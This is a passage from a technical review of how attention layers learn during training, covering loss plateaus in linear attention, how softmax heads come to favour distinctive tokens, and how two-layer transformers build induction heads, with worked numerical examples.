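This is a weighted sum of four products, each of which depends on the prompt but not on the weights. Let $z$ be the list of all such products ($D^2$ of them in general). They are cubic features of the prompt, because $\beta$ already multiplies inputs by outputs and $z$ multiplies the result by the query. If $v$ now stands for the list of value weights of all $H$ heads, and row $h$ of a matrix $W$ holds the entries of $M_h$, the whole layer becomes

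$$\hat y_q=v^\top Wz .$$

This is a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit per head, the type of network that Saxe and colleagues had analysed in 2013. The features contain all of the layer's nonlinearity in the prompt, and training does not change them. Its gradient-flow equations are

$$\tau\frac{dW}{dt}=v\left(E[y_qz^\top]-v^\top W\,E[zz^\top]\right),\qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt}=W\left(E[y_qz^\top]-v^\top W\,E[zz^\top]\right)^\top,$$

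where $E$ is an average over prompts and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The expression in brackets measures how much of the relation between features and answers the network has yet to learn.

These equations have two sets of fixed points. In the first, the bracket is zero, so $v^\top W$ is the best linear fit to the features and the loss is at its minimum. In the second, $v$ is zero and every row of $W$ is uncorrelated with the target, so the output is zero. The second set includes the point where all the weights are zero. This point is unstable, so weights that start close to it will eventually leave, and there is no other solution where they can get stuck on the way to the minimum. Zhang, Singh and colleagues add that, because of the equivalence, existing convergence proofs for deep linear networks can be used for linear attention with many heads, which the single-head theorem does not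 cover.

The equivalence also explains why Zhang, Singh and colleagues can describe the trained layer's algorithm as approximate least squares while von Oswald and colleagues describe it as a step of gradient descent. One step is enough to approximate least squares if the learning rates include the inverse of the right covariance matrix, which the layer learns during training.

### The plateau and the drop

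If the input entries are independent with variance 1, the equations reduce to one that can be solved by hand. The target then correlates only with the products $\beta_ax_{q,a}$, in which both factors have the same index, and it correlates equally with all $D$ of them. From a tiny start, the part of each $M_h$ that grows is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix. Meanwhile, gradient flow keeps the difference $vv^\top-WW^\top$ constant. If that difference starts near zero, the value weights and the key-query weights grow in step, and a single number describes them all. The prediction at time $t$ is

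$$\hat y_q(t)=\sigma(t)\,\beta^\top x_q .$$

At every moment, the layer carries out one step of gradient descent on the prompt, and all that training changes is the learning rate $\sigma$. Its equation is

$$\tau\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sqrt D\,\sigma\,(1-c\sigma),\qquad c=1+\frac{D+1}{N}.$$

The first factor of $\sigma$ makes growth proportional to what is already there. The bracket slows growth as $\sigma$ approaches $1/c$, the final value that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett had found. If $\epsilon$ is the initial scale of the weights (the overall size of $v$ or $W$), then $\sigma$ starts at $\epsilon^2/\sqrt D$ and the solution is

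$$\sigma(t)=\frac{e^{2\sqrt D\,t/\tau}}{c\left(e^{2\sqrt D\,t/\tau}-1\right)+\sqrt D/\epsilon^2}.$$

This is a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve that a single mode of a deep linear network follows. The average squared error at each moment is $D(1-2\sigma+c\sigma^2)$. The following results are for two initial scales, with $D=4$, $N=31$ and $\tau=1$.

| Time | $\sigma$ from scale 0.01 | Loss | $\sigma$ from scale 0.001 | Loss |
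|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 4.00 | 0.0000005 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 3.98 | 0.00003 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 3.06 | 0.001 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.779 | 0.59 | 0.074 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.859 | 0.56 | 0.721 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.861 | 0.56 | 0.858 | 0.56 |

Both runs end at $\sigma=31/36\approx0.86$. The first reaches half that value at time 2.44, and the second, which starts smaller, at time 3.59. In both, $\sigma$ takes 1.10 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, so a smaller start delays the drop in loss but does not slow it.

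As in the earlier two-weight example, the weights change smoothly throughout training. In the run from scale 0.01, $\sigma$ grows about 55-fold in the first unit of time, but the loss falls by only half a percent because $\sigma$ is still tiny. In the next unit, $\sigma$ grows another 47-fold, and the loss falls visibly. The loss curve alone might suggest that the layer learned nothing for a long time and then learned suddenly, but the logarithm of $\sigma$ follows an almost straight line that bends only near the end. So a sudden drop in loss is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden cause. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve, though, so this explanation may not apply to every sudden drop in a larger model.

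The plateau depends on small starting weights. At an initial scale of 0.5, the formula gives a halfway time of only 0.44. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also found in simulations that larger starting weights shortened the plateau, until the loss decayed from the beginning of training. They note that starting weights used in practice often fall between these extremes.

For inputs with unequal variances, nobody has a full formula, but the plateau lasts for roughly

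$$t_{\text{plateau}}\approx\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert}\ln\frac1\epsilon ,$$

where $\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Lambda^2$. In the worked example this gives 2.30 and 3.45, slightly before the halfway times. Doubling the variance of every input would cut the wait to a quarter. The key-query weights then also change direction during training. They first line up with the correlation between features and answers, and turn towards the final solution as the loss falls.

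Extra heads add little here because the conserved difference forces the key-query matrices of all heads to become multiples of one another. Eight heads therefore end up computing the same thing up to scale. Linear attention does not always show a single drop in loss, because the same layer with separate key and query matrices can go through several drops.

### Several drops in one layer

Changing the task can also produce several drops. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, kept the merged key-query matrix but made each output a vector with as many entries as the input. The hidden rule is then a matrix, and so is the part of the value weights that matters. They also assumed that the input covariance, all the hidden matrices and the model's weights share one set of characteristic directions (eigenvectors), which lets the equations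 separate. If $s$ is the variance of the inputs along one direction, the strength $a$ of the layer's response in that direction follows

$$\frac{1}{\eta Ps^2}\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(1-a\,s_\infty),\qquad s_\infty=\frac{(N+1)s+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N},$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate of training and $P$ the number of training tasks. Each direction has its own sigmoid, and its speed is proportional to $s^2$.

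Suppose the inputs vary along two directions with variances 2 and 1, prompts have 31 pairs, and both responses start at 0.0001. In units of $1/(\eta P)$, the layer has half learned the first direction at time 1.05 and the second at 4.54. The first is 90% complete by 1.33, but the second does not reach 10% until 3.45, so the loss plateaus a second time in between. In the scalar task of Zhang, Singh and colleagues, all directions share each head's single value weight, so once that weight has grown, it speeds up learning in every direction. Here each direction has its own value weight, which must grow from near zero separately. The single drop in loss therefore depends on both the merged matrix and the form of the output.

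Mainali and Teixeira describe their result as the exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, in which the model learns from one randomly drawn example or small batch at a time. Their formula gives the average course of training when the learning rate is small, but not the random fluctuations around that average. It also requires long prompts and the shared directions, which natural data would not have. Within these limits, it closely matched their simulations.

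Mainali and Teixeira also used the theory to choose what to measure in nonlinear models. One measure was effective rank, which describes how many directions a weight matrix spreads its strength across. In attention-only models with two to four layers, effective rank dipped around the time that in-context learning appeared, especially for the query-key matrices. It did not dip in a one-layer model that failed at the task. In a separate model that showed grokking, the directions of one set of weight matrices settled only when performance on new examples improved, long after the training loss had fallen. The timing matched in these few models, but they did not intervene on the weights to test whether the changes in direction caused the improvements.

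### Training on a limited number of prompts

All the formulas so far average over an unlimited supply of training data. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training dynamics for a finite set of $P$ prompts. Their study, from November 2026, replaces the value matrix with the identity and trains only the merged key-query matrix. Without a second trainable factor, the prediction is linear in the weights. Each independent combination of weights then approaches its final value exponentially,

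$$u_i(t)=u_i^*\left(1-e^{-\lambda_it}\right),$$

if training starts from zero. The rate $\lambda_i$ depends on the training prompts and on weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero.

Like the linear model with one layer of weights described earlier, this model has no initial plateau. Bai and Huang could start training with all weights at exactly zero, where Zhang, Singh and colleagues' layer would stay forever. If the value weight is fixed at 1 in the earlier example with $D=4$ and $N=31$, $\sigma$ also starts to rise at once and is halfway to 0.86 at time 0.60. The simplification therefore makes the model unsuitable for studying sudden learning, but it lets researchers solve the equations for any particular training set.

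With such a solution, Bai and Huang could track the error on training prompts and on new prompts separately. For inputs with ten entries and prompts of 100 pairs, the layer has 110 weights that affect its answer. When they trained it on ten prompts, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new prompts rose. Each prompt supplies one equation for the 110 weights, so many settings of the weights can fit ten prompts but fail on new ones. With 100 training prompts, the error on new prompts fell steadily.

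The gap between the two errors falls sharply as the number of training prompts increases, and Bai and Huang use a rough threshold for that gap to mark where memorising gives way to generalising. Inputs with more entries require more training prompts, while longer prompts lower the error on new prompts. As the number of training prompts grows, the learned key-query matrix comes to resemble the identity, as in the gradient-descent construction. Von Oswald and colleagues had seen a similar dependence. A layer trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks did not match gradient descent, but one trained on more than 2,048 tasks matched it almost perfectly.

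## How does a single softmax head learn which tokens to attend to?

In several models with one layer and one head, researchers have worked out how training divides the softmax head's attention among tokens. This division depends on which tokens help predict the answer and on how the model represents its attention scores.

### Common and distinct tokens

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies next-token prediction. Each training sequence consists of a long context, a last token that supplies the query, and the next token, which the model must predict. The head attends to the context but not to the query token. The model scales the attention-weighted average of the context to unit length, and an output layer turns the result into a prediction. The model has no MLP, residual connection or positional encoding. In place of the embeddings and the key and query matrices, one table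 $z$ holds a trainable attention score for every pair of tokens. A second table does the same for the output layer, and both tables start at zero.

Suppose every sequence ends in "it" and the next token is either "barks" or "purrs". Since "it" appears in both cases, the model has to use the preceding context to predict which comes next. Before "it barks", the context is 40% "the", 40% "dog" and 20% "bone", in random order. Before "it purrs", the context is 40% "the", 40% "cat" and 20% "milk", also in random order. Tian and colleagues would call "the" a common token, because it occurs with more than one next token. The other four context words are distinct tokens, because each occurs with only one.

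In a very long context, each token's share equals its probability $p_l$, and the total attention weight on token $l$ is

$$c_l=\frac{p_l\,e^{z_l}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{z_k}} .$$

At the start all scores are zero, so the weights on "the", "dog" and "bone" are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Tian and colleagues assume that the output layer learns much faster than attention. This lets them solve for the output layer while treating attention as constant, then put the solution into the equations for attention. In those equations, the score of a distinct token always rises, at a rate proportional to the square of its attention weight. "Dog" starts with twice the weight of "bone", so its score initially rises four times as fast. The score of "the" falls because "the" makes the two kinds of context look alike.

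| Growth factor of "dog" | Score of "dog" | Weight on "the" | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "bone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The growth factor is $e^{2z}$, where $z$ is the score of "dog". For any two distinct tokens in the same context, the squared ratio of their weights, minus one, grows in proportion to this factor. In this example, that quantity goes from 3 to 300. "Bone" is as reliable a clue as "dog", and its weight rises at first, but its score can never exceed 0.14, and "dog" ends up with much more weight.

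The head therefore comes to favour distinct tokens and, among those, the frequent ones. The theorems assume a much larger vocabulary than this example has. Tian and colleagues' proof that common tokens lose weight covers only two cases, one where there is a single common token and one where there are several and the data are symmetric in a particular way.

### Why attention nearly stops changing

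The growth factor's rise slows over time, which keeps "dog" from quickly taking all the weight. One reason is that attention learns from the output layer's remaining errors, which shrink as the predictions improve. The other is that attention learns only while the two kinds of context overlap, and this overlap shrinks as "the" loses weight.

Tian and colleagues estimate that the slowdown sets in after about

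$$t_0\approx\frac{2K\ln M}{\eta_Y}$$

training steps, where $K$ is the number of possible next tokens, $M$ the size of the vocabulary and $\eta_Y$ the learning rate of the output layer. With 10 next tokens, a vocabulary of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.5, that is about 280 steps. Before the slowdown, which is the "scan" of the title, the growth factor can rise roughly in proportion to time. After it, the "snap", the factor rises only with the logarithm of time. Going from 1,000 steps to a million would then raise the upper bound on the growth factor by only about 64%. Attention looks finished, although the gradient never reaches zero. This part of the analysis is rougher than the rest, because it assumes a single common token and treats some changing quantities as constant.

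A faster output layer should make the slowdown start earlier and leave attention spread over more tokens. Both happened in a test with 30 tokens when the researchers raised the output layer's learning rate from 1 to 10. In larger synthetic tests, attention became more spread out only once the output layer's learning rate was more than about twice that of attention. The proof requires this difference in speed because, if both tables changed at similar rates, Tian and colleagues could not solve for one while holding the other constant.

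The theory covers plain gradient descent. With Adam, the head settled on different sets of distinct tokens at different learning rates, and Tian and colleagues did not explain why. They also trained one-layer and three-layer models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using ordinary embeddings and plain gradient descent. Attention in the first layer again became concentrated and then stopped changing. The same group later analysed a model with an MLP.

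### A cycle of focus and dilution

Chen and colleagues found that attention can also concentrate on one token, spread out again and repeat the cycle. They used the Markov sequences described earlier, in which the next token depends only on the current one. With a repeat probability of $\lambda=0.8$, a token with 5% frequency is followed by itself 81% of the time. One token is much more frequent than the rest. They trained the model's embeddings, key and query matrices and output matrix, all from very small random weights. The model has no residual connection, so information about the current token can reach the output only through attention.

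Training begins with a stage Chen and colleagues call condensation. The embeddings and output weights grow while attention barely changes. All the embeddings line up in one direction, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. The model then predicts the overall token frequencies, whatever the current token is.

That state is a saddle point, and the weights can leave it only if the key and query matrices grow. During this growth, called the focus stage, the score between two tokens becomes proportional to the product of their frequencies, so every token attends more to the most frequent one. With frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%, as in one of the experiments, the second most frequent token at first gives 75% of its attention to the most frequent one. If each score is ten times the product of the two frequencies, that share rises to 90%.

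Stronger attention then changes the embeddings, which leads to dilution. The most frequent token's embedding moves in the opposite direction from the other tokens' embeddings, which shrank in the experiments. A token with a shorter embedding has smaller scores, so it attends less to the most frequent token. If the other three embeddings in the example shrink by half, the share of attention on the most frequent token falls from 90% to 85%.

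At this point the model can tell the most frequent token from the others, but it cannot properly separate the others from one another. If those other tokens were all equally frequent, training would get stuck. For a vocabulary of three tokens, Chen and colleagues proved that a small difference in frequency between the two rarer ones lets training escape. The embeddings start to grow in a new direction, at a rate proportional to that difference.

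In the experiments, the cycle then repeated with the next most frequent token. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same process restarts among the remaining tokens, but they have not proved this. The results they did prove depend on small starting weights, which keep training near one saddle point at a time, where their linear approximations hold.

They also trained this model on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one WikiText example, attention from the word "continue" spread out, focused on whitespace, spread out again and then settled on "continue" itself.

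### Does the difference come from the data or the model?

In both accounts, the attention weight on a token is proportional to its frequency times the exponential of its score, so frequent tokens start with an advantage. In both, attention also can't learn until the output layer has learned something. Tian and colleagues assume that the output layer learns faster, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model the delay follows from the small starting weights.

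A token that is frequent everywhere loses attention in *Scan and Snap*, but in the Markov model it gains attention first. Much of this difference comes from the data. In a long Markov sequence, every token appears in the context whatever the next token is, so the head has no distinct tokens to find. Markov data also violate *Scan and Snap*'s assumption that each next token always follows the same query token.

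Dilution, on the other hand, seems to come from the model. One embedding affects all of a token's scores, so when the embedding shrinks, the scores shrink together. In Tian and colleagues' table, each pair of tokens has its own score, and there are no separate embeddings to shrink.

These explanations come from comparing the equations, since neither group trained its model on the other's synthetic data. Both groups used WikiText with trainable embeddings, but one reported that attention froze and the other that it shifted repeatedly, so the type of data cannot explain the difference. The groups used different optimisers and starting weights, and Chen and colleagues followed a few selected tokens, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

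### Attention based on position alone

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The architecture doesn't specify which patches are neighbours, but after training, neighbouring patches have similar positional encodings. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) proves that a one-layer, single-head model trained by gradient descent can learn this kind of structure.

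The patches in the synthetic images belong to hidden groups that are the same in every image. In each image, all the patches in one group contain a certain feature with the same sign, positive or negative, and that sign is the image's label. In the other groups, the feature appears occasionally and with random signs.

Adding up all the patches does not reveal the label. Suppose an image has nine groups of four patches, and the feature adds up to 4 in the signal group and to 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2 and −2 in the others. These sums total −1, which has the wrong sign, but their cubes total 47, which has the right sign. The model of Jelassi and colleagues applies a cubic or higher odd power after attention, so it can do this, but it has to learn which patches to add together.

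The model's attention scores depend only on the positions of two patches, and the researchers train the table of scores directly. In an idealised version with unlimited data, symmetry reduces the table to two scores, one for pairs in the same group and one for pairs in different groups. The value vector, which detects the feature, is learned first, but attention is still nearly even, so the model cannot yet classify the images reliably. The score within groups then grows faster than the score between groups. Finally, the value vector grows again and the loss falls. As in the two language models, attention is learned after the part of the model that uses its output. The researchers then extended the proof to a finite training set and random starting weights.

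A model can predict well without finding the groups. Jelassi and colleagues proved that the same task has another solution, in which no patch attends mainly to its own group. They also trained a one-layer model on images of pure Gaussian noise, with labels that depended on groups of neighbouring patches. The model made few errors without learning the groups, so the result depends on having data with a signal group as well as a suitable model.

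Finding the groups helps with later tasks. If the learned attention stays fixed and only the value vector is retrained for a new feature, the number of examples needed grows far more slowly with the number of patches than it does for a method that has no information about the groups.

This proof relies on attention that uses the patches' positions and ignores their contents. That restriction separates learning which positions to attend to, through the scores, from learning which features to detect, through the value vector. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, position-only attention reduced a multilayer vision transformer's accuracy fairly little, from 71.9% to 68.9%. It would not work for the "barks" and "purrs" example, where the useful words can be anywhere in the context.

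### The spectrum of a trained key-query matrix

When a task has hundreds of features, following each score through training is impractical. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) instead calculated what a softmax head looks like at the minimum of its loss. In their model, one matrix $W$ is both the key and the query matrix (tied attention), so the key-query matrix is $S=WW^\top$, up to scaling. The value matrix is the identity. Each token is a vector of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and a similar head with a hidden key-query matrix $S_0$ produces the correct outputs.

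Their main result concerns the spectrum of $S$, meaning its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along each of its characteristic directions. The trained matrix has the same spectrum as

$$a\,\text{ReLU}(S_0+\delta Z-\epsilon I),$$

where $Z$ is a random symmetric matrix and the ReLU sets negative eigenvalues to zero. The number $\delta$ measures the noise that comes from having limited training data, $\epsilon$ reflects weight decay and $a$ is an overall scale. The theory gives all three.

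For example, let $\delta=1$, $\epsilon=1.5$ and $a=1$, and suppose the eigenvalues of $S_0$ are 5, 3 and otherwise zero. The noise spreads the zeros between −2 and 2 and moves the large eigenvalues to 5.2 and 3.33. The subtraction then lowers these two to 3.7 and 1.83. Only about 7% of the noise eigenvalues are still positive, all below 0.5, and the ReLU sets the others to zero. The resulting spectrum has a spike at zero, a small block of noise and two outliers, which are the features the head has learned. If $S_0$ also had an eigenvalue of 0.5, it would not stand out from the noise.

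More training data lowers $\delta$, so weaker features emerge from the noise one after another. Deep linear networks also learn the strongest features first, but they do so over the course of training rather than as the amount of data grows. If the eigenvalues of $S_0$ fall off as a power law, the error also falls as a power law in the amount of data. In one case that Boncoraglio and colleagues tested, the theory predicts that eight times as much data halves the part of the error that more data can remove, over a certain range of data sizes.

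Training $W$ with weight decay pushes weak eigenvalues of $S$ all the way to zero, because penalising the squared entries of $W$ amounts to penalising the sum of the eigenvalues of $S$. Training $S$ directly with the same weight decay penalises the squares of the eigenvalues, which shrinks them without removing them. In the tests, where $S_0$ had few features, training $W$ gave consistently lower errors, even though training $S$ directly allows more solutions. Results also depend on the parametrisation in studies that describe attention as separating tokens by the widest possible margin.

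Boncoraglio and colleagues support their result with a proof sketch, not a full proof. The predicted errors and spectra closely matched those of models they trained with Adam, with $d$ between 100 and 400. These runs matter because the theory describes the best solution but does not show that training reaches it. The calculation requires a high-dimensional limit, in which $d$ goes to infinity and the number of training sequences grows as $d^2$. Random fluctuations then average out, and a few numbers determine the whole spectrum. The calculation also assumes that tokens vary equally in every direction, although trained transformers show a similar mix of noise and outliers in their spectra.

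## How do two attention layers learn to copy a pattern from the context?

The single heads described so far score an earlier token by its identity or position. Such a head can learn that "dog" is a useful word, but it can't easily pick out the word that came after "dog" last time, because that word's vector doesn't record what preceded it. A second attention layer removes this limitation by making induction heads possible. Researchers have worked out how training builds this two-layer circuit in several simplified models.

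### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues added layers one at a time to see what each made possible. The zero-layer model can learn only bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". It represents them in the table $W_UW_E$. In deeper models, this table represents the bigrams that the other parts don't predict.

One attention layer adds skip-trigrams, three-token patterns whose first token can be anywhere earlier in the text, as in "keep … in mind". Each head amounts to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table determines how strongly the current token attends to an earlier one, and the output-value table determines how an attended token changes the logits. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore say they understand the one-layer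 model only as one understands a large database. They can look up entries, but nobody could hold them all in their head.

Splitting a three-token pattern between two tables leads to predictable errors. In "keep … in mind", the query-key table links "in" to "keep", and the output-value table links "keep" to "mind". If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", it must raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" too. Elhage and colleagues often found these errors in trained one-layer models.

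Most heads in these models use much of their capacity for copying. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. They attended mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next, according to statistics learned in training. After "Mr", for example, such a head could repeat a surname from earlier in the text because surnames often follow "Mr". It could not use the fact that two otherwise unrelated words had appeared together earlier in the text.

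### An induction head on a short sequence

With two layers, the output of a first-layer head can change the queries, keys or values of a second-layer head. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, only the changes to keys were significant. A single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, changed the keys of a few second-layer heads, the induction heads. Most other heads still worked roughly like skip-trigram heads.

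Suppose the text is a start marker followed by "Ada Byron met Ada". At each position, the first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds a copy of it to the current vector. The head's value and output matrices transform the copy, so the model can distinguish "Ada is the previous token" from "Ada is the current token". In the second layer, the query from the final "Ada" matches keys containing "Ada is the previous token". The table uses assumed scores of 5 for a match and 0 for everything else.

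| Token | Previous token, copied in by layer 1 | Layer 2 score for the query "Ada" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (none) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Ada | (start) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Byron | Ada | 5 | 0.97 |
| met | Byron | 0 | 0.01 |
| Ada | met | 0 | 0.01 |

The head's value and output matrices then raise the logit of the token it attended to, and the model predicts "Byron".

This procedure works for any repeated token, even if the training data never contained the pair. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the tokens that were about to recur. When the current token had not occurred before, the heads attended to the start marker and had little effect. Olsson and colleagues (2022) later tracked how these heads form in larger language models.

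### What one layer would need

The absence of induction heads from a few one-layer models doesn't prove that one layer is insufficient. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, supplied a proof for long contexts. For a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, they showed that

$$hmp\ \ge\ c\,n,$$

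where $n$ is the length of the context and $c$ is a constant. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than $n$.

The proof uses a communication puzzle. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must work out her $i$-th bit from it. Since she doesn't know $i$, her message has to determine all her bits, so it must be at least $k$ bits long.

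Alice and Bob can turn the puzzle into an induction task. They write down Alice's bits, and Bob puts a question mark before the bit he needs and a 0 before each of the others. They end the sequence with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 0, 1, 1 and Bob needs the second, the sequence is 0, 0, ?, 1, 0, 1, ?. The token after the first question mark is 1, which is the bit Bob needs.

A head's output at the final position is a weighted average over all the tokens. In a one-layer model, each token's contribution depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark, so Alice can add up the contributions of her bits without knowing $i$. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her tokens' value vectors and their total weight, which takes about $mp$ bits. Bob adds in his own tokens and computes the model's answer. With $h$ heads, the message has about $hmp$ bits,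 and this can't be much less than $k$, about half the length of the sequence.

Alice could not do this in a two-layer model. The first layer would already have mixed Bob's question mark into the vector of the bit that follows it, so Alice's contributions would depend on $i$.

Sanford and colleagues let the model apply any function to each position after attention, so adding an MLP there would not get around the bound. But the bound limits only what a model can represent, and it matters only when the context is long compared with the model's size.

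An induction head of order $k$ matches the last $k$ tokens instead of only the last one. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under an additional assumption, that an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer cannot represent induction heads of order four or more.

### Weights as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues studied how gradient descent builds the circuit. Their sequences imitate the character statistics of Shakespeare, except that each sequence has its own rule for what follows a few trigger characters. In one sequence, for example, "a" is always followed by "b" and "t" by "s". A two-layer model with one head per layer and ordinary MLPs predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

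The bound by Sanford and colleagues doesn't explain this gap. With sequences of 256 tokens, Alice would need to send only about 128 bits, and one head with 128-entry vectors at 16 bits of precision can carry about 2,000 bits. The one-layer model must fail for another reason, such as the restricted form of its attention scores or the solutions that training can reach.

To follow the two-layer model's training, Bietti and colleagues used the partly frozen version described earlier. They treated each trained matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors $(u_i,v_i)$ as a sum of products:

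$$W=\sum_i v_iu_i^\top .$$

If the vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then $Wu_i=v_i$, so the matrix maps each stored vector to its partner. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles. With 128 entries, the dot product of two such vectors is typically about 0.09 in size, so multiplying $u_1$ by $W$ gives $v_1$ plus small multiples of the other stored $v_i$.

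An induction head needs three such memories.

| Trained matrix | Pairs that it stores | Role in "Ada Byron met Ada" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 key matrix | Each position and the one before it | "Byron" attends to the first "Ada" |
| Layer 2 key matrix | Each trigger and its "previous token" copy | The final "Ada" attends to "Byron" |
| Layer 2 output matrix | Each attended token and the same token as a prediction | "Byron" becomes the prediction |

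Gradient descent forms memories of this kind. Bietti and colleagues proved that when the embeddings are fixed, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is itself a sum of products of input and output vectors. A gradient step strengthens the link between an input and an output if the output follows the input more often than the model predicts, and weakens it otherwise. When the input is a sum of several vectors, the parts unrelated to the output tend to average out.

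The memories formed in order from the output matrix backwards. When the researchers froze different matrices for the first 300 training steps, the key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained. The output matrix could learn the right pairs while attention was still spread evenly over the context, because when a trigger reappears, the correct character is certain to be somewhere in the context, while other characters are no more common than usual. The layer 2 key matrix was then easier to learn if it was trained before the layer 1 key matrix. When all the matrices were trained together, the model learned the general character statistics first and the induction head later.

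The induction head formed more slowly when the training data had fewer triggers, only rare triggers, or triggers that changed from sequence to sequence. Models trained with characters chosen uniformly at random after each trigger also did well when those characters followed the usual bigram statistics, but models trained on the usual statistics did less well on unusual pairs.

Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps can produce the whole induction head in a simplified setting. The first step changes only the layer 2 output matrix, the second only the layer 2 key matrix and the third only the layer 1 key matrix. The theorem shows that each gradient contains the required memory, but the researchers imposed the order of the steps. In experiments, the memories tend to form in a similar order during ordinary training.

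### How the gradient finds the right earlier token

An induction head needs its first layer to attend to the previous token because, in text, each token helps predict the next. Other data may have different dependencies. In a list of input-output pairs, for instance, each output depends on its own input, but the next input depends on neither. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies how transformers learn which earlier token each token depends on.

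The training task uses a fixed hidden graph that assigns each position at most one earlier position as its parent. Each sequence has a new random table of transition probabilities that determines how each token depends on its parent. Because the graph is the same for all sequences, the model must learn it during training, but it must estimate the table from the context each time.

If every token's parent is the token before it, the sequence is a Markov chain and an induction head solves the task. For a context such as "A B … A C … A", the head averages over the tokens that followed A and predicts B and C with equal probability. In Bietti and colleagues' task, one earlier occurrence of the trigger is enough, because the same character always follows a given trigger within a sequence.

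Nichani and colleagues used a two-layer attention-only model with merged key-query matrices. Their version, called a disentangled transformer, appends each head's output to the existing vector instead of adding it, so information from different heads stays separate. Because the vectors can grow, the researchers could prove that this version is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer.

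Their main result is that the gradient of the first attention layer measures how much information the tokens at two positions carry about each other. This measure, a form of mutual information, is zero if the tokens are independent. In a chain with two equally common states, where each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, it is 0.64 for neighbours, 0.41 for tokens two apart and 0.26 for tokens three apart. Each step from token to token can only lose information, so the measure is largest between a token and its parent, and training strengthens attention to the parent the most. The first layer's table of attention between positions ends up as a copy of the hidden graph.

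The theorem assumes that each token has at most one parent and that sequences are much longer than the number of possible tokens. Like the proof by Bietti and colleagues, it also assumes that the model is trained in prescribed stages. It shows that the model learns the graph through training, without the researchers building it in. In experiments with ten possible tokens and 20 positions, trained models learned the predicted weights for a variety of graphs. When tokens had several parents, the models spread the graph over several heads. Nichani and colleagues had constructed a solution of this kind by hand but had not proved that training would find it.

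### Learning in stages on Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied the Markov-chain version of this task in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. According to Nichani and colleagues, the transformers in that study first predicted each token from its overall frequency in the context, then from the frequencies of token pairs, and then from those of longer patterns if the data contained them.

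A simple two-state chain shows why the loss falls in steps. Suppose state a is followed by another a 90% of the time, and state b is followed by a 30% of the time. Over a long sequence, 75% of the states are a. Giving both states equal probability yields a loss of 0.69. Using the overall frequencies lowers it to 0.56, and using the correct pair frequencies lowers it to 0.40. A model with nearly uniform attention can estimate overall frequencies by averaging the context, but it needs two coordinated attention layers to estimate pair frequencies. The loss can therefore stay near 0.56 until the model learns that coordination.

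Edelman and colleagues' theory covers two steps of gradient descent on a simplified linear transformer trained on two-state Markov chains. They observed the full series of stages in experiments.

### Training in 19 dimensions

In ordinary training, every weight changes at once, which neither of the staged proofs describes. Muşat and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a task in which the model sees $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label.

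They first trained a standard two-layer attention-only transformer and inspected its weights. Each trained matrix had one dominant pattern, and together these patterns formed an induction head. They then built a disentangled model with merged key-query matrices and no value matrices. It has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of an item's vector, so a model with $D=64$ has 114,688.

Muşat and colleagues proved that gradient descent moves these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large $D$ is. They assumed that all weights start at exactly zero, that every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the vectors for items, labels or positions does not change the data distribution.

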